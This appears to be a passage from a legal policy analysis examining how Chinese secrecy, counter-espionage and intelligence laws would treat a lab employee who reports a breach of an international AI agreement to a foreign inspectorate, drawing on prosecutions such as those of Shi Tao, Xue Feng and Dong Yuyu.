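
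Shi was first represented by a different lawyer, Guo Guoting, from the one who made this argument. The authorities revoked Guo's licence two weeks before the trial and later placed him under house arrest, according to CECC's *Appeals Court Upholds 10-Year Sentence for Journalist Shi Tao* (2005). They released Shi in August 2013, about 15 months before the end of his term, based on the dates in Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Shi Tao (师涛)*.

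Unlike Shi, Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist, apparently had no warning, and his case is closer to the engineer's. In 2005 he helped his employer, the American consulting firm IHS, buy a database with the locations and reserves of 32,115 oil wells and prospecting sites. Dui Hua Foundation's *Beijing Court Upholds Verdict Against American Geologist on State Secrets Charge* (2011) reports that both Xue and IHS believed it was an ordinary commercial product. The authorities classified the information only after the sale. State security officers detained Xue in November 2007, and he waited a year to see a lawyer. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years for gathering intelligence and illegally supplying state secrets. A higher court upheld the sentence in February 2011, when IHS was still selling the data.

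CECC's *Beijing Court Sentences American Geologist to Eight Years for State Secrets* (2010) lists breaches of Chinese criminal procedure in the case, including that the investigators, the prosecutors and the court all exceeded time limits. Xue also showed American consular officials burns on his arms that he said his interrogators had made. The court could do little for him about the classification itself, since Chinese courts have no power to question an agency's decision that something is a state secret, according to a 2007 report by the advocacy group Human Rights in China that CECC cites.

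China Economic Review's *US geologist gets 8 years under state secrets law* quotes Joshua Rosenzweig of Dui Hua as saying that people can't always know beforehand that such a transaction is wrong. The wells in the database mostly belonged to PetroChina, a subsidiary of a large state-owned enterprise, which made it easier to connect the data to national interests. Records from a private AI laboratory would be less directly connected to those interests, but officials who could classify a commercial product after its sale could presumably do the same to a training log.

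In the case of the journalist Gao Yu, the dispute was over the evidence that she had sent Document No. 9, a Communist Party directive. It lists subjects that officials should keep out of public debate, including press freedom and judicial independence. According to an AFP report in NewsMobile, prosecutors said that a researcher affiliated with the agriculture ministry gave her a copy in 2013 and that she sent it over Skype to the head of a Hong Kong publishing house. The publisher denied receiving it from her.

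Gao Yu's lawyer, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China Jails Gao Yu For Seven Years For 'Leaking State Secrets'*, said the only evidence against her was a confession broadcast on state television, and that she had made it after threats against her son. He said the prosecution had no computer or Skype records. In April 2015 the court sentenced her, at 71, to seven years, although many overseas outlets had already obtained the directive she was accused of leaking. A higher court cut the sentence to five years that November, and the authorities then let her serve it outside prison on medical grounds.

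The death sentences that the security services have publicised involve quite different conduct. An assistant engineer named Liu copied a large volume of classified files before resigning from a research institute. He later ran up debts, contacted a foreign spy agency and offered to sell it the files. The agency paid very little and broke off contact, so he travelled through several countries looking for another buyer. He was convicted of both espionage and illegally providing state secrets. Global Times' *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation* (2025) relays the Ministry of State Security's account, which omits the court, the date and the institute's name.

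In November 2026 a publisher linked to the secrecy administration announced a death sentence for an official surnamed Ma. AP reports that he had signed an agreement with a foreign intelligence service and received more than a million yuan for information that included 35 classified items. One of his first disclosures was an internal telephone directory, according to The Straits Times' *China sentences official to death for spying for foreign power* (2026). Nessuno tocchi Caino's *CHINA* (2025) records that a former ministry official surnamed Zhang received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, in a case the Ministry of State Security described in September 2025. Reprieved death sentences usually become life imprisonment.

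Liu and Ma sold secrets to spies. An insider who gave one report to an inspectorate and took no money would have done something very different, and it would be misleading to present death as her likely punishment. If officials declared the material top secret, ten years in prison would be a more realistic fear. Shi Tao received that sentence for a page of notes, although he took no part in any spy agency's work.

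Other cases involve material less obviously secret than Liu's:

- A Chengdu court gave the former head of a state company's overseas branch six years for espionage in November 2023, and confiscated 500,000 yuan. Radio Free Asia's *Former Chinese state company executive gets 6 years for 'spying'* reports that he had passed "corporate intelligence" to foreign agencies.
- A Japanese woman received six years for spying over something that was not a state secret, according to a 2025 briefing by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls.
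- A young university scholar surnamed Li offered internal data to a foreign nongovernmental organisation in return for chances to publish in international journals. Global Times (2025) reports that state security officers stepped in.

The nearest parallel to a public-interest report concerns Xinjiang, the western region where foreign governments and researchers have accused China of using forced labour. In April 2023 the Communist Party's top law-enforcement commission publicised six national security cases. According to the South China Morning Post, they included Chinese citizens being punished for giving overseas organisations documents about Xinjiang. Some of the documents had supported the forced-labour allegations. A violation of an AI agreement would be similar, because other countries would object to it, the Chinese government would deny it, and outsiders could hardly check it without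 internal documents.

No known conviction under Article 111 concerns AI. The closest chip case involves a South Korean former Samsung engineer who had worked for the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT. South Korean media reported in October 2024 that state security officers had detained him in Hefei in December 2023 on suspicion of espionage. Few judgments become public, so the lack of a known AI conviction is weak evidence that the risk is low. Officials have reportedly discussed using national security law against leaks of proprietary AI technology, so a first case may come.

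### Whether good motives are a defence

Neither Article 111 nor the 2001 interpretation contains a public-interest defence. A defendant's reason for disclosing isn't part of the offence, so proving that the report was true or exposed a crime would not lead to an acquittal.

A defendant could draw two arguments from the general part of the Criminal Law. Under Article 13, acts that are clearly minor and do little harm are not crimes. That could help with a trivial piece of intelligence, but proof that a state had broken a treaty is not trivial. Under Article 21, which covers necessity, a person bears no criminal responsibility for damage they had no choice but to cause to avert a present danger, including a danger to the public interest.

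An engineer who believed that a model was about to cause a disaster could try the second argument, necessity. She would have to show that the danger was immediate and that she had no other way to avert it, and the prosecution would ask why she hadn't called the Cyberspace Administration. A breach of a computing limit wouldn't meet that test by itself, because the limit exists to prevent dangers that may be years away. Necessity would therefore usually fail in the cases an inspectorate would most want reported. Her motive could still reduce the sentence within the band.

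Hong Kong shows that a Chinese jurisdiction can write such a defence into its secrecy law. The city has its own legal system, and its Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, in force since March 2024, created a defence of "specified disclosure". A defendant must meet three conditions:

1. The purpose was to reveal a serious threat to public order, safety or health, or that something was seriously affecting the government's lawful performance of its functions.
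2. The disclosure went no further than this purpose required.
3. The public interest in disclosing manifestly outweighed the public interest in keeping the secret.

In applying the third condition, the court considers, among other things, whether the person had a practicable alternative. Heung reports in *Hong Kong's Article 23 bill includes public interest defence* that officials added the defence after suggestions during the public consultation. Journalists' groups welcomed it, though one feared the threshold was too high.

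The threshold for Hong Kong's specified disclosure defence is probably too high for most reports about AI. A treaty violation isn't on the list of qualifying disclosures, so an insider in Hong Kong would have to argue that the training run itself seriously threatened public safety. Reporting abroad could also fall under Article 29 of the National Security Law that Beijing imposed on the city in 2020. That article punishes stealing or unlawfully providing state secrets or intelligence on national security for a foreign country or an overseas body, and specified disclosure is no defence to it. JURIST's *Unpacking Hong Kong’s New National Security Law Features* (2024) nonetheless describes the 2020 law as not covering the theft of state secrets. The Hong Kong defence is therefore most useful to someone who discloses inside Hong Kong. It wouldn't help the engineer, whose mainland employer and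 records put her under the Criminal Law wherever she met the recipient.

### Whether democracies do the same

CECC's *Silencing Critics by Exploiting National Security and State Secrets Laws* acknowledges that most countries have laws to protect national security, then criticises how China uses Article 111 against political dissent. A fair comparison has to recognise that an American with evidence of a secret government training run would also be in serious legal trouble.

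The main American statute, the Espionage Act of 1917, is broader than Article 111 in one respect, because it punishes anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it, at home or abroad. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison for each offence. Giving such information to a foreign government, with intent or reason to believe that it will harm the United States or benefit that government, can bring life imprisonment or, in a few circumstances, death. The Act doesn't formally require the information to be classified, either.

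It also has no public-interest defence, and American courts have generally refused to let leakers argue that their motives were good. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months in prison for sending a news website one classified report on Russian election interference. The objection is right on this point. If variant B happened on a classified Pentagon project in America, the engineer's counterpart could go to prison for telling an international inspectorate.

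The two countries differ more over ordinary commercial information. The American offence covers information relating to the national defence, while Article 111 extends to unpublished matter that bears on national "interests", which could include economic interests. American courts have also limited what counts as national defence information. In 1945 an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for a German company, because his sources were open to the public. In China, Xue Feng went to prison for eight years over a database that was on sale when his employer bought it. A private American laboratory's logs of a commercial run would probably not be national defence information, though an employee who disclosed them could still face a trade-secret claim.

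An American defendant can also contest whether the material relates to national defence. The prosecution has to prove to a jury that it does, and a judge can reject the government's theory, as happened in Heine's case. A 1980 statute on classified evidence lets courts restrict what the public hears, but it doesn't allow the government to convict someone in a wholly secret trial. In China the secrecy authorities decide whether the material is secret, the trial is usually closed, and the court has no jury independent of the Party.

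A British case suggests that legal limits can protect even people whom a government suspects of spying. The prosecution of two men accused of spying for China collapsed in 2025. Beaver (2026), in *Outdated Laws Blamed For China Spy Case Collapse*, reports that a parliamentary committee identified outdated legislation as the root cause. The alleged spying predated Britain's National Security Act of 2023, so prosecutors had to use a secrecy law from 1911. The committee warned that similar problems could still arise under the newer law.

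American prosecutors normally publish indictments, and the government announces sentences under the defendants' full names. The US Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents* (2026) is a recent example, though the men were sentenced for acting as foreign agents, not for leaking. An insider in California can therefore read what earlier defendants disclosed, what they argued and what sentence they received, and can ask a lawyer how her own case compares. An engineer in China has only a defendant's surname, a warning and perhaps a cartoon from the Ministry of State Security to go by.

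Congress has also created channels through which intelligence staff can take classified complaints to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. These channels do not protect staff who report to a foreign inspector. An AI agreement that relied on insider reporting would need new exceptions in both countries' criminal laws, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably refuse to have China change its law first.

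## The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law

The Criminal Law sets the prison terms for passing secrets abroad. The Counter-Espionage Law governs the investigation before any prosecution, and lets state security organs punish lesser cases without prosecution. It defines espionage, gives officers powers to search and question people, and sets out what employers should guard against. The legislature passed it in 2014, largely by transferring provisions from an older National Security Law, as Jeremy Daum explains in The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China’s revision to the anti-espionage law?* (2023). The legislature adopted a revised version on 26 April 2023, which took effect on 1 July. The official English text is in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023).

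### What counts as espionage

Article 4 lists six kinds of espionage:

1. endangering national security for, or together with, an espionage organisation
2. joining such an organisation, accepting a task from it or "surrendering to" it
3. obtaining or providing certain material, where an overseas party other than an espionage organisation is involved
4. attacking the networks of state bodies, secret-related organisations or key information infrastructure for, or together with, an espionage organisation
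5. telling an enemy what to attack
6. "other espionage activities"

An insider report is most likely to come under item 3, because the overseas party needn't have any connection to spying. It could be an international inspectorate, a newspaper or a university.

Item 3 covers stealing, spying out, illegally buying or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, or any other "document, data, material or article" that bears on national security or interests. The item applies only if the overseas party does this itself, instigates or funds someone else to do it, or colludes with someone in China who does it.

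The 2014 version covered only state secrets and intelligence, according to Hogan Lovells' *Definition of "Espionage Activities"*. The Supreme People's Court defines intelligence as covering only matters that are unpublished or should not be published. The phrase added in 2023 has no such limit. Read literally, it could cover a collection of public procurement notices and job advertisements that together reveal the location of a data center. The addition matters less for the engineer, because her logs are unpublished and officials could already have called them intelligence.

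She has an argument based on the word "illegally". The law doesn't explain what makes it illegal to provide a document, so the natural reading is that another rule must forbid it, such as the State Secrets Law or a data export rule. Her lawyer could say that sending out a private company's unclassified logs only breaks her employment contract. The authorities could answer with Article 7, which forbids citizens to do anything that endangers the "security, honor or interests of the state". But if that were enough to make a disclosure illegal, the word "illegally" would exclude almost nothing.

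Item 3 is narrower in one way than Article 111 of the Criminal Law because it requires a link to an overseas party, while Article 111 requires only an overseas recipient. An engineer who acted entirely alone might fall outside item 3 but still be guilty under Article 111.

### Whether an unprompted report is collusion

The law doesn't define collusion (勾结), but the State Council's implementing rules, *中华人民共和国反间谍法实施细则* (2017), do. The State Council wrote them for the 2014 law and doesn't appear to have replaced them. CISTEC's *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足* (2023) recommends them as an aid to reading the revised law, and lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Data Protection And Cybersecurity Alert* (2023) use them in the same way. Under the rules, a person colludes by:

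- planning or carrying out espionage jointly with an overseas party
- carrying out espionage after accepting an overseas party's money or direction
- establishing contact with an overseas party, obtaining its support or help, and carrying out espionage

The State Council's *Detailed Rules for Implementing the State Security Law* (1994) had nearly the same definition of collusion. The definition is circular, because every form of collusion requires espionage, and under item 3 collusion may be what turns a disclosure into espionage. It is therefore useful mainly for working out what kind of relationship with the overseas party is enough to count as collusion.

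A Reuters report reposted by International Christian Concern (2017) interpreted the rules as treating any contact with a harmful group, or any assistance, as collusion. That reading is too broad, since the text requires contact, help and espionage together. Suppose the engineer writes to the inspectorate on her own initiative, attaches her calculation and never hears back. Under the wording of the rules, she hasn't colluded, because nobody has planned the report with her, paid her, directed her or helped her.

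But a useful report rarely ends with one message. An inspector would want to know which building the chips were in and whether the insider could get the next week's logs. Advice on how to send the files safely would count as help, and asking for more logs could count as direction. Once the insider acted on either, the relationship would fit the definition. The law therefore treats a report more severely the more the inspectorate does to check it. Even a single unanswered message could lead to prosecution under Article 111 if the logs counted as intelligence.

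### Inspectorates that invite or pay for reports

Neither the law nor the rules define "instigate" (指使), which ordinarily means directing someone to do something. A treaty clause inviting anyone with evidence to come forward isn't addressed to a particular person, so the better reading is that it doesn't instigate anyone. A letter to named employees of a Chinese laboratory would be harder to defend on that ground.

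A case that Chinese media publicised in April 2023 suggests that officials use the word "instigate" loosely. Li ran a Shenzhen consultancy that audited supply chains for overseas companies, and he accepted work from an overseas nongovernmental organisation in the hope of finding more clients. According to *重案公布！伸向新疆的“黑手”*, a Chinese account of the case, the organisation kept asking increasingly detailed questions about Xinjiang even though the audits had found no forced labour. Li realised that the answers could support foreign sanctions but continued for the money. The account says the organisation "instigated" a domestic company to collect specific information, although on these facts it was a customer buying a service. If an inspectorate hired a Chinese firm to audit data centers, officials could describe the contract in the same words.

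Payment is riskier still. The 2017 rules define funding as giving money, premises or materials to someone who carries out espionage, or for use in espionage. Under the first part of that definition, the money doesn't have to precede or motivate the disclosure. A reward paid months later could count, as could a flat abroad or a secure telephone. An AI agreement that promised informants money and a new home would strengthen the case against any who remained in China, even though it would help those who got out.

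The rules also create a risk for the inspectors. They list acts that endanger national security but are not espionage, and the state security organs can use their counter-espionage powers against these too. One is a meeting between an overseas individual and someone in China who is strongly suspected of endangering national security, if the visitor breaks the relevant rules and ignores a warning not to meet. Officials could therefore name the engineer as a suspect, warn an inspector to stay away from her, and treat any later interview as a violation. Another is inventing or distorting facts and publishing information that endangers national security. Officials could apply this to a public post about a training run that the government denied had taken place.

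### Dong Yuyu and the Japanese embassy

The rules are stricter if the recipient is an espionage organisation or its agent. The Ministry of State Security decides who qualifies, and Japan's foreign ministry warns its citizens that it is unclear which organisations and people that includes. The 2023 revision also added the term 投靠, which the official English text translates as "surrendering to" an espionage organisation. It means going over to someone for support or protection. It requires neither a task nor a payment, so it could describe an engineer who took her evidence to an embassy, if the embassy counted as an espionage organisation.

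A Beijing court apparently treated the Japanese embassy as an espionage organization when it convicted Dong Yuyu, an editor and senior columnist at the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily. Dong had spent a year at Harvard on a Nieman Fellowship for journalists and had met foreign diplomats and reporters for decades. On 21 February 2022, the authorities detained him at a Beijing hotel while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat. They held him in a secret location for half a year, according to Michigan Public (2024), and prosecutors indicted him for espionage in March 2023. He denied the charge. The court tried him in secret and sentenced him to seven years in prison on 29 November 2024.

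*China sentences journalist detained at meal with Japanese diplomat to 7 years* (Wu, 2024) reports that a judge read out the verdict against Dong Yuyu, but the court gave no copy to his lawyers or relatives. The known details of the court's reasoning come from the Dong Family's *Family Statement on Dong Yuyu’s Verdict and Sentencing* (2024). It says the judgment treated the Japanese embassy as an espionage organisation and named two diplomats as its agents, including Hideo Tarumi, then the ambassador. The authorities had also suggested that Dong's fellowships at American and Japanese universities were payment from foreign governments.

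The family is not a neutral source, and without the judgment outsiders can't tell what Dong was supposed to have given the diplomats. But the family's account names specific people and, if accurate, matters a great deal for an AI agreement. The family points out that China had accepted Tarumi as ambassador, and that his official status didn't make it safe for a Chinese citizen to meet him. An inspectorate's office in Beijing would also be there with China's consent, and some of its staff would probably come from foreign governments. The Ministry of State Security could call the inspectorate an espionage organisation after the engineer's visit, unless the agreement barred China from doing so.

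The Beijing High Court upheld the sentence in late 2025. In August 2026 surgeons removed a cancerous tumour from Dong's lung, and by November he was back at prison labour for eight or nine hours a day, five days a week, according to his son. Tuttle (2026) adds in *Two years after sentencing in China, Dong Yuyu, NF ’07, remains consigned* that Dong's wife can see him for 30 minutes a month.

### The South Korean chip engineer

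The closest known case to an insider report about AI is the detention of a South Korean engineer in Hefei in December 2023. He had spent nearly 20 years in South Korea's chip industry working on ion implantation, the step that adds impurities to silicon to control how it conducts. In 2016 the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT hired him as one of its first ten South Korean specialists, and he later worked for two other Chinese chip companies. The Korea Times' *Korean man detained in China on espionage charges* (2024) reports that the Hefei authorities suspected him of leaking chip information to South Korea while he was at CXMT. Prosecutors took over the case in May 2024 and placed him in formal detention. A former colleague said the engineer had no clearance for core technology.

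China's foreign ministry confirmed the arrest in October 2024 without giving details. Taipei Times (2024), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the suspected recipients were South Korean authorities.

A later report, *국정원에 반도체 유출 알린 한국 기술자, 중국서 반간첩법으로 3년째 구금* (김, 2026), describes an engineer whom China had held for nearly three years under the Counter-Espionage Law after he told South Korea's National Intelligence Service about signs that South Korean chip technology was leaking. The agency tried to negotiate his release and failed. He is almost certainly the man in the Hefei case, because the dates match.

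If so, he was an insider reporting what he took to be wrongdoing. To South Korea he was exposing the theft of its technology, but to China he was passing a Chinese company's information to a foreign spy agency. Reporting to an intelligence service put him in a much worse position than reporting to an inspectorate would have, because an intelligence service is the clearest example of an espionage organisation. However, he had a foreign government willing to bargain for him. The engineer at the Chinese laboratory probably wouldn't, as a Chinese citizen.

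### How much the 2023 revision changed

The revision alarmed foreign companies. In June 2023 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) warned in *Safeguarding Our Future* that the new definition was so ambiguous that Beijing could treat any document or data as relevant to national security. The ODNI expected legal risks for companies, journalists, academics and researchers.

A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage law* (2023) is much calmer, arguing that the new wording hardly changed criminal liability because the Supreme People's Court's 2001 interpretation already covered unmarked material. This argument relies on the broader reading of the interpretation, but the separate category of intelligence leads to much the same result. The firm also notes that most of the investigative powers were already in the 2014 law or the 2017 rules, and that the revision added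 limits. Officers may now question a summoned person for no more than eight hours, or 24 in complex cases that may lead to detention or prosecution.

Daum agrees that the old terms were already very broad. He told The China Project that the state security organs had enormous discretion before the revision, which "doubled down on that, rather than fixing the problem". In an AFP report carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2023), he expected a chilling effect on Chinese citizens who have contact with foreigners.

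Chinese officials and state media defend the revision as precise. Liu (2024), in *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision*, says the revision "moderately expanded" the range of protected material. In an April 2025 statement, the Ministry of State Security argued that each category in Article 4 has clear conditions. It gave an assurance that people don't commit espionage if they aren't acting for a foreign spy organisation and haven't done things such as illegally providing state secrets or intelligence. The assurance wouldn't cover an engineer who sent intelligence to an inspectorate with no spies involved, because she would meet only the first condition.

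The two cases support Daum's and A&O Shearman's view that the wording changed little. The authorities detained Dong 16 months before the revised law took effect. The Korea Times calls the chip engineer the first South Korean charged under the revised law, but he had changed employers twice since the suspected leaks, so the leaks probably predate it too. ODNI was right about how broadly the definition could be read, but an insider with unpublished records was already in danger before the revision.

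The cases also suggest that the new limits on questioning offer little protection. They apply to a summons under the Counter-Espionage Law. Once officers open a criminal case, the Criminal Procedure Law governs instead, and Dong spent half a year in a secret location. *The New Amendments to the PRC's Counter-Espionage Law*, a commentary on the revision, argues that the secret police are free to ignore the law whenever they want.

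### Colleagues, devices and employers

The engineer might want a colleague to check her calculation first. If she told him she planned to send it to an overseas inspectorate, he might have to report her. Article 16 requires anyone who discovers espionage to tell a state security organ promptly. If he told the police or another state body instead, that body would have to pass the report to state security immediately. The law doesn't set a separate penalty for failing to report, so a colleague who kept quiet would be in little danger at first.

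That changes when investigators arrive, because Article 32 requires people to answer truthfully and hand over evidence. Under Article 60, someone who knows that another person has committed criminal espionage and withholds evidence can be detained for up to ten days, or prosecuted if the refusal is itself a crime. Under the 2017 rules, the colleague counts as knowing once state security officers have expressly told him that she committed a crime endangering national security, even if he had never thought of her report as a crime. The Counter-Espionage Law makes no exception for spouses, lawyers or journalists.

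A friend risks more by helping an insider than by staying silent. If the friend knows the insider is committing espionage and lends her a laptop or a spare room, the friend faces the same administrative penalties as she does.

Article 25 also lets officers inspect the electronic devices, facilities and software of "relevant" people and organisations. They need approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above and must show their work certificates, but they don't need a court order. Nor does the article require them to suspect the owner of espionage, as Article 28 does before a search of someone's body or premises. Inspecting the laboratory's scheduling system could show who had opened the logs, and inspecting her phone could turn up a draft report she had never sent. If officers find a security problem, they order the owner to fix it, and may seize the equipment if the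 owner refuses or the danger remains. Internet and telephone companies must also assist investigations.

Every company in China has a general duty to guard against espionage and train its staff to do so. Articles 17 to 20 demand more of "key entities", organisations that the state considers especially vulnerable. They must:

- assign counter-espionage responsibilities to particular departments and staff
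- train and supervise employees, and check on people who have left secret-related posts and are still in their post-employment secrecy period
- isolate or close off places where they keep confidential information
- install technical protection for important sites, networks and information systems

Under the Ministry of State Security's precaution rules, *反间谍安全防范工作规定* (2021), industry regulators help the state security organs draw up the list of key entities. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know about China’s Counter-Espionage Law* says most foreign companies have only the general duties. A leading Chinese AI laboratory seems more likely to be listed, especially if it works for the government, but the law doesn't require officials to publish the names.

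These measures would make insider reporting harder even if nobody intended that. Software that flags an employee for copying six weeks of logs can't distinguish a plan to sell them from a plan to report a treaty violation. An employer that ignored the alert would risk an official warning, and in serious cases the managers responsible could also face penalties.

### Penalties short of a crime, and leniency

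When espionage isn't serious enough to be a crime, the state security organs decide the penalty. China Daily's English text gives these maximums for individuals:

| Conduct | Detention | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage under Article 4 | 15 days | 50,000 yuan, or five times the gains if they reach 50,000 yuan |
| Knowingly helping or hiding someone engaged in espionage | 15 days | The same |
| Withholding evidence of criminal espionage from investigators | 10 days | 30,000 yuan |
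| Illegally obtaining or holding classified documents | 10 days | None |

In each case officers may give a warning instead of detention. China Daily reported at the time that a December 2022 draft would have allowed fines of 100,000 yuan, or ten times the gains. The legislature later halved both amounts. If an inspectorate paid the engineer a reward of 200,000 yuan, the fine could still be anything from 200,000 to a million yuan, and the state could also confiscate the reward.

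A small leak might lead to no more than fifteen days' detention, which is far shorter than the years that Dong and Xue Feng received. But A&O Shearman points out that the law doesn't say what state of mind an administrative penalty requires. Carelessness might be enough, so officers could punish someone who sent a log to a foreign colleague without thinking about national security. That person could ask for a hearing before the decision, apply for a review within 60 days after it, and then sue, but the authorities could respond to a challenge by treating the case as a crime.

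The law gives a person who has already made a report a strong reason to confess. Article 55 allows a lighter penalty, or none, for anyone who surrenders voluntarily or performs "meritorious" service, and provides for a reward if the service is significant. The 2017 rules count exposing other offenders and helping to capture them as meritorious. An engineer who regretted her report could therefore seek leniency or a reward by identifying the inspector who wrote back, or the colleague who checked her figures. An inspectorate would have to assume that any source in China might do this, and couldn't safely let one source know about another.

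### Protection for those who report to the state

The same law offers protection, praise and rewards to people who report espionage to the state security organs (Article 9). Article 16 requires those organs to publish telephone numbers, mailboxes and online platforms for reports and to keep informants' details confidential. Article 46 lets informants request protection if helping puts them or a close relative in danger, and it provides compensation for lost property. Another article provides for resettling people who have contributed to counter-espionage work and need to move.

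A 2017 campaign offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for reports of suspicious activity, according to The China Project. In June 2022 the Ministry of State Security issued national measures for rewarding citizens who report acts that endanger national security. CISTEC's *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その 2）* (2023) translates the measures in full.

Article 52 forbids retaliation against anyone who has assisted a state security organ, and Article 60 sets a penalty of up to ten days' detention for it. Article 52 also protects people who complain about the state security organs themselves. They can go to a higher state security organ, a supervisory body or prosecutors, who must investigate and tell them the result. In April 2023 the ministry opened a telephone line and a mailbox for such complaints. These are for reporting officers who break the law or abuse their powers, so the engineer could use them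 if officers mistreated her, but they aren't meant for reports that a company has exceeded a computing limit.

Designers of an AI agreement would want most of these provisions for their own informants, but this law protects only people who report to the Chinese authorities. If the engineer told her colleague she was about to write to the inspectorate and he reported her to the state security hotline, he would be entitled to confidentiality, protection from retaliation and perhaps a reward. The law offers her nothing comparable for reporting the training run to the inspectorate.

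## The 2017 National Intelligence Law

The National Intelligence Law sets a duty to support the work of China's intelligence agencies, which is wider than the Counter-Espionage Law's duty to report spying and help investigate it. The NPC Standing Committee passed the National Intelligence Law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. It was the first public Chinese law on the country's intelligence agencies, and foreign politicians often cite it as proof that Chinese companies and citizens cannot refuse to spy. It would affect the engineer mainly through what officials could ask of her, her colleagues and her employer, since it doesn't directly forbid an employee to tell outsiders about a training run.

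### The duty to assist

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law". They must also keep any secrets they learn about that work. Under Article 14, as summarised in English by Du and Yu (2020), an intelligence agency working lawfully "may require" any relevant organisation or citizen to give necessary help.

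Three kinds of agency have this power: the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. The military agencies answer only to the Central Military Commission, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. So a civilian ministry that had promised inspectors free access to staff could not, on its own, order a military intelligence unit not to use this power.

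The law doesn't define intelligence. Article 2 says that intelligence work should inform major state decisions and protect interests that include sovereignty, public welfare and economic development. Article 11 is more specific and tells intelligence agencies to collect information about conduct that endangers China's security and interests, if an overseas party carries out, instigates or funds it, or if people in China and overseas collude in it. The agencies use the information to prevent, stop or punish the conduct.

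Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect people's lawful interests. Article 27 lets anyone report an intelligence officer who breaks the law or abuses their powers. Like the complaint channel in the Counter-Espionage Law, Article 27 covers misconduct by officers, not by laboratories.

Article 28 sets the penalties for obstructing lawful intelligence work. The intelligence agency can recommend that the offender's employer discipline them, or the police or a state security organ can impose a warning or up to 15 days' detention. If the obstruction is a crime, the Criminal Law applies, and its Article 277 allows up to three years in prison for deliberately obstructing state security work, even without violence, if the consequences are serious.

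Article 29 sets the same administrative penalties for leaking state secrets related to intelligence work. It is narrower than Article 7, which protects any secret of intelligence work, classified or not. Someone who revealed an unclassified request from an intelligence officer would breach Article 7 but not Article 29. Officials could still treat the leak as obstruction or use another law against it.

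The Standing Committee's *Decision on Revising Six Laws* (2018) amended the law on 27 April of that year, but dealt mainly with other subjects such as border quarantine. It made an administrative change to this law, adding the departments for veterans and medical insurance to the bodies that must help resettle people who have contributed to intelligence work. The duties and penalties stayed the same. A Japanese translation from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, still listed the 2018 version as current in March 2026. The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 includes no revision of the law, though it leaves room for unlisted bills on national security.

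### Defence or offence

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argued that the law moved citizens' duties from defence to offence. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 had required organisations to prevent and stop spying against China. The new law also required them to help China's own agencies gather information on almost any subject. Tanner noted that it gives nobody an explicit right to refuse and doesn't distinguish obstruction from failing to help. He contrasted it with Executive Order 12333, a basic US intelligence directive, which defines its terms and limits what agencies may collect about Americans.

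Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University took the opposite view in the Financial Times, writing that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that intelligence work must be defensive. Article 11 partly supports him, since it directs the agencies towards threats with a foreign connection, but it doesn't forbid them to collect anything else. Article 10 lets them work inside and outside China by whatever lawful means they need, and the aims in Article 2 go well beyond defence. The drafters may have intended the limit Gu describes, but the text doesn't contain it.

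Jeremy Daum, in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024), doubts that Article 7 was meant to make people actively gather or share information. He notes that help must be "in accordance with law", which could make it subject to restrictions in other laws, such as the one on personal information. Enforcement is also weak, since the penalties apply to obstruction and not to failing to volunteer help. Daum still doesn't find this very reassuring, because China can spy without Article 7 and people would find it hard to resist a direct request from security officers.

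Carlsson (2025) makes a similar assessment in *Kinas underrättelselag*, published by the Swedish National China Centre. She argues that the duty to assist was not new for Chinese citizens and that the law confirmed an existing practice. In her view, people comply because of the party-state's power and long custom, so the law makes no practical difference to them. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) also described the law as partly an attempt to catch up, consolidating practices that other countries had built decades earlier.

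A draft from May 2017 listed enterprises and social groups among those who had to help, while the final law lists only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner sees this change as a concession, although he doubts that it will give foreign companies much relief. But Carlsson thinks the legislature chose the general word to leave nobody out. Her reading is more convincing, because "any organisation" plainly includes a company. The engineer's laboratory would have to assist under either version.

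Tanner and Daum are both right about the text, which sets few limits on what officers may ask for but gives little basis for punishing someone who merely does nothing. Neither Tanner nor Carlsson cites a case of a person punished under Article 28 for declining to help. But an employee who wanted to rely on Daum's reading would have no good way to test it first. As Tanner observes, the law provides no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over one, and a company's complaint might go only to the agency that made the demand. American companies also receive secret demands for customer records, called national security letters, but they have challenged both the letters and their confidentiality clauses in court.

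### Finding the person who reported

Suppose the engineer has written to the international inspectorate, and a state security organ learns that somebody at the laboratory has done so. The authorities could regard her report as conduct with a foreign connection that harms China's interests, which Article 11 directs the agencies to look for. They could ask people to help find her even on Gu's defensive reading, so the dispute over defence and offence makes little difference here.

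Article 14 of the law lets the agency require the laboratory's help. Under Article 16, officers with approval and identification may enter restricted areas, question people, and consult or take records. Few people in the scheduling system's access records would have had a reason to look at six weeks of entries.

The Counter-Espionage Law already gives state security organs stronger powers for such a search, including penalties for withholding evidence. According to China Daily's text of that law, postal and courier companies must also assist, so sending a drive by post would not avoid the problem. The National Intelligence Law adds a separate power for police and military intelligence units to ask for help, and it obliges people to keep quiet about intelligence work. Her manager could hand over the access records and be forbidden to tell her.

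Yahoo and Shi Tao's wife both handed over evidence against him to the Chinese authorities more than a decade before Article 7 existed, so repealing it would do little to protect an insider.

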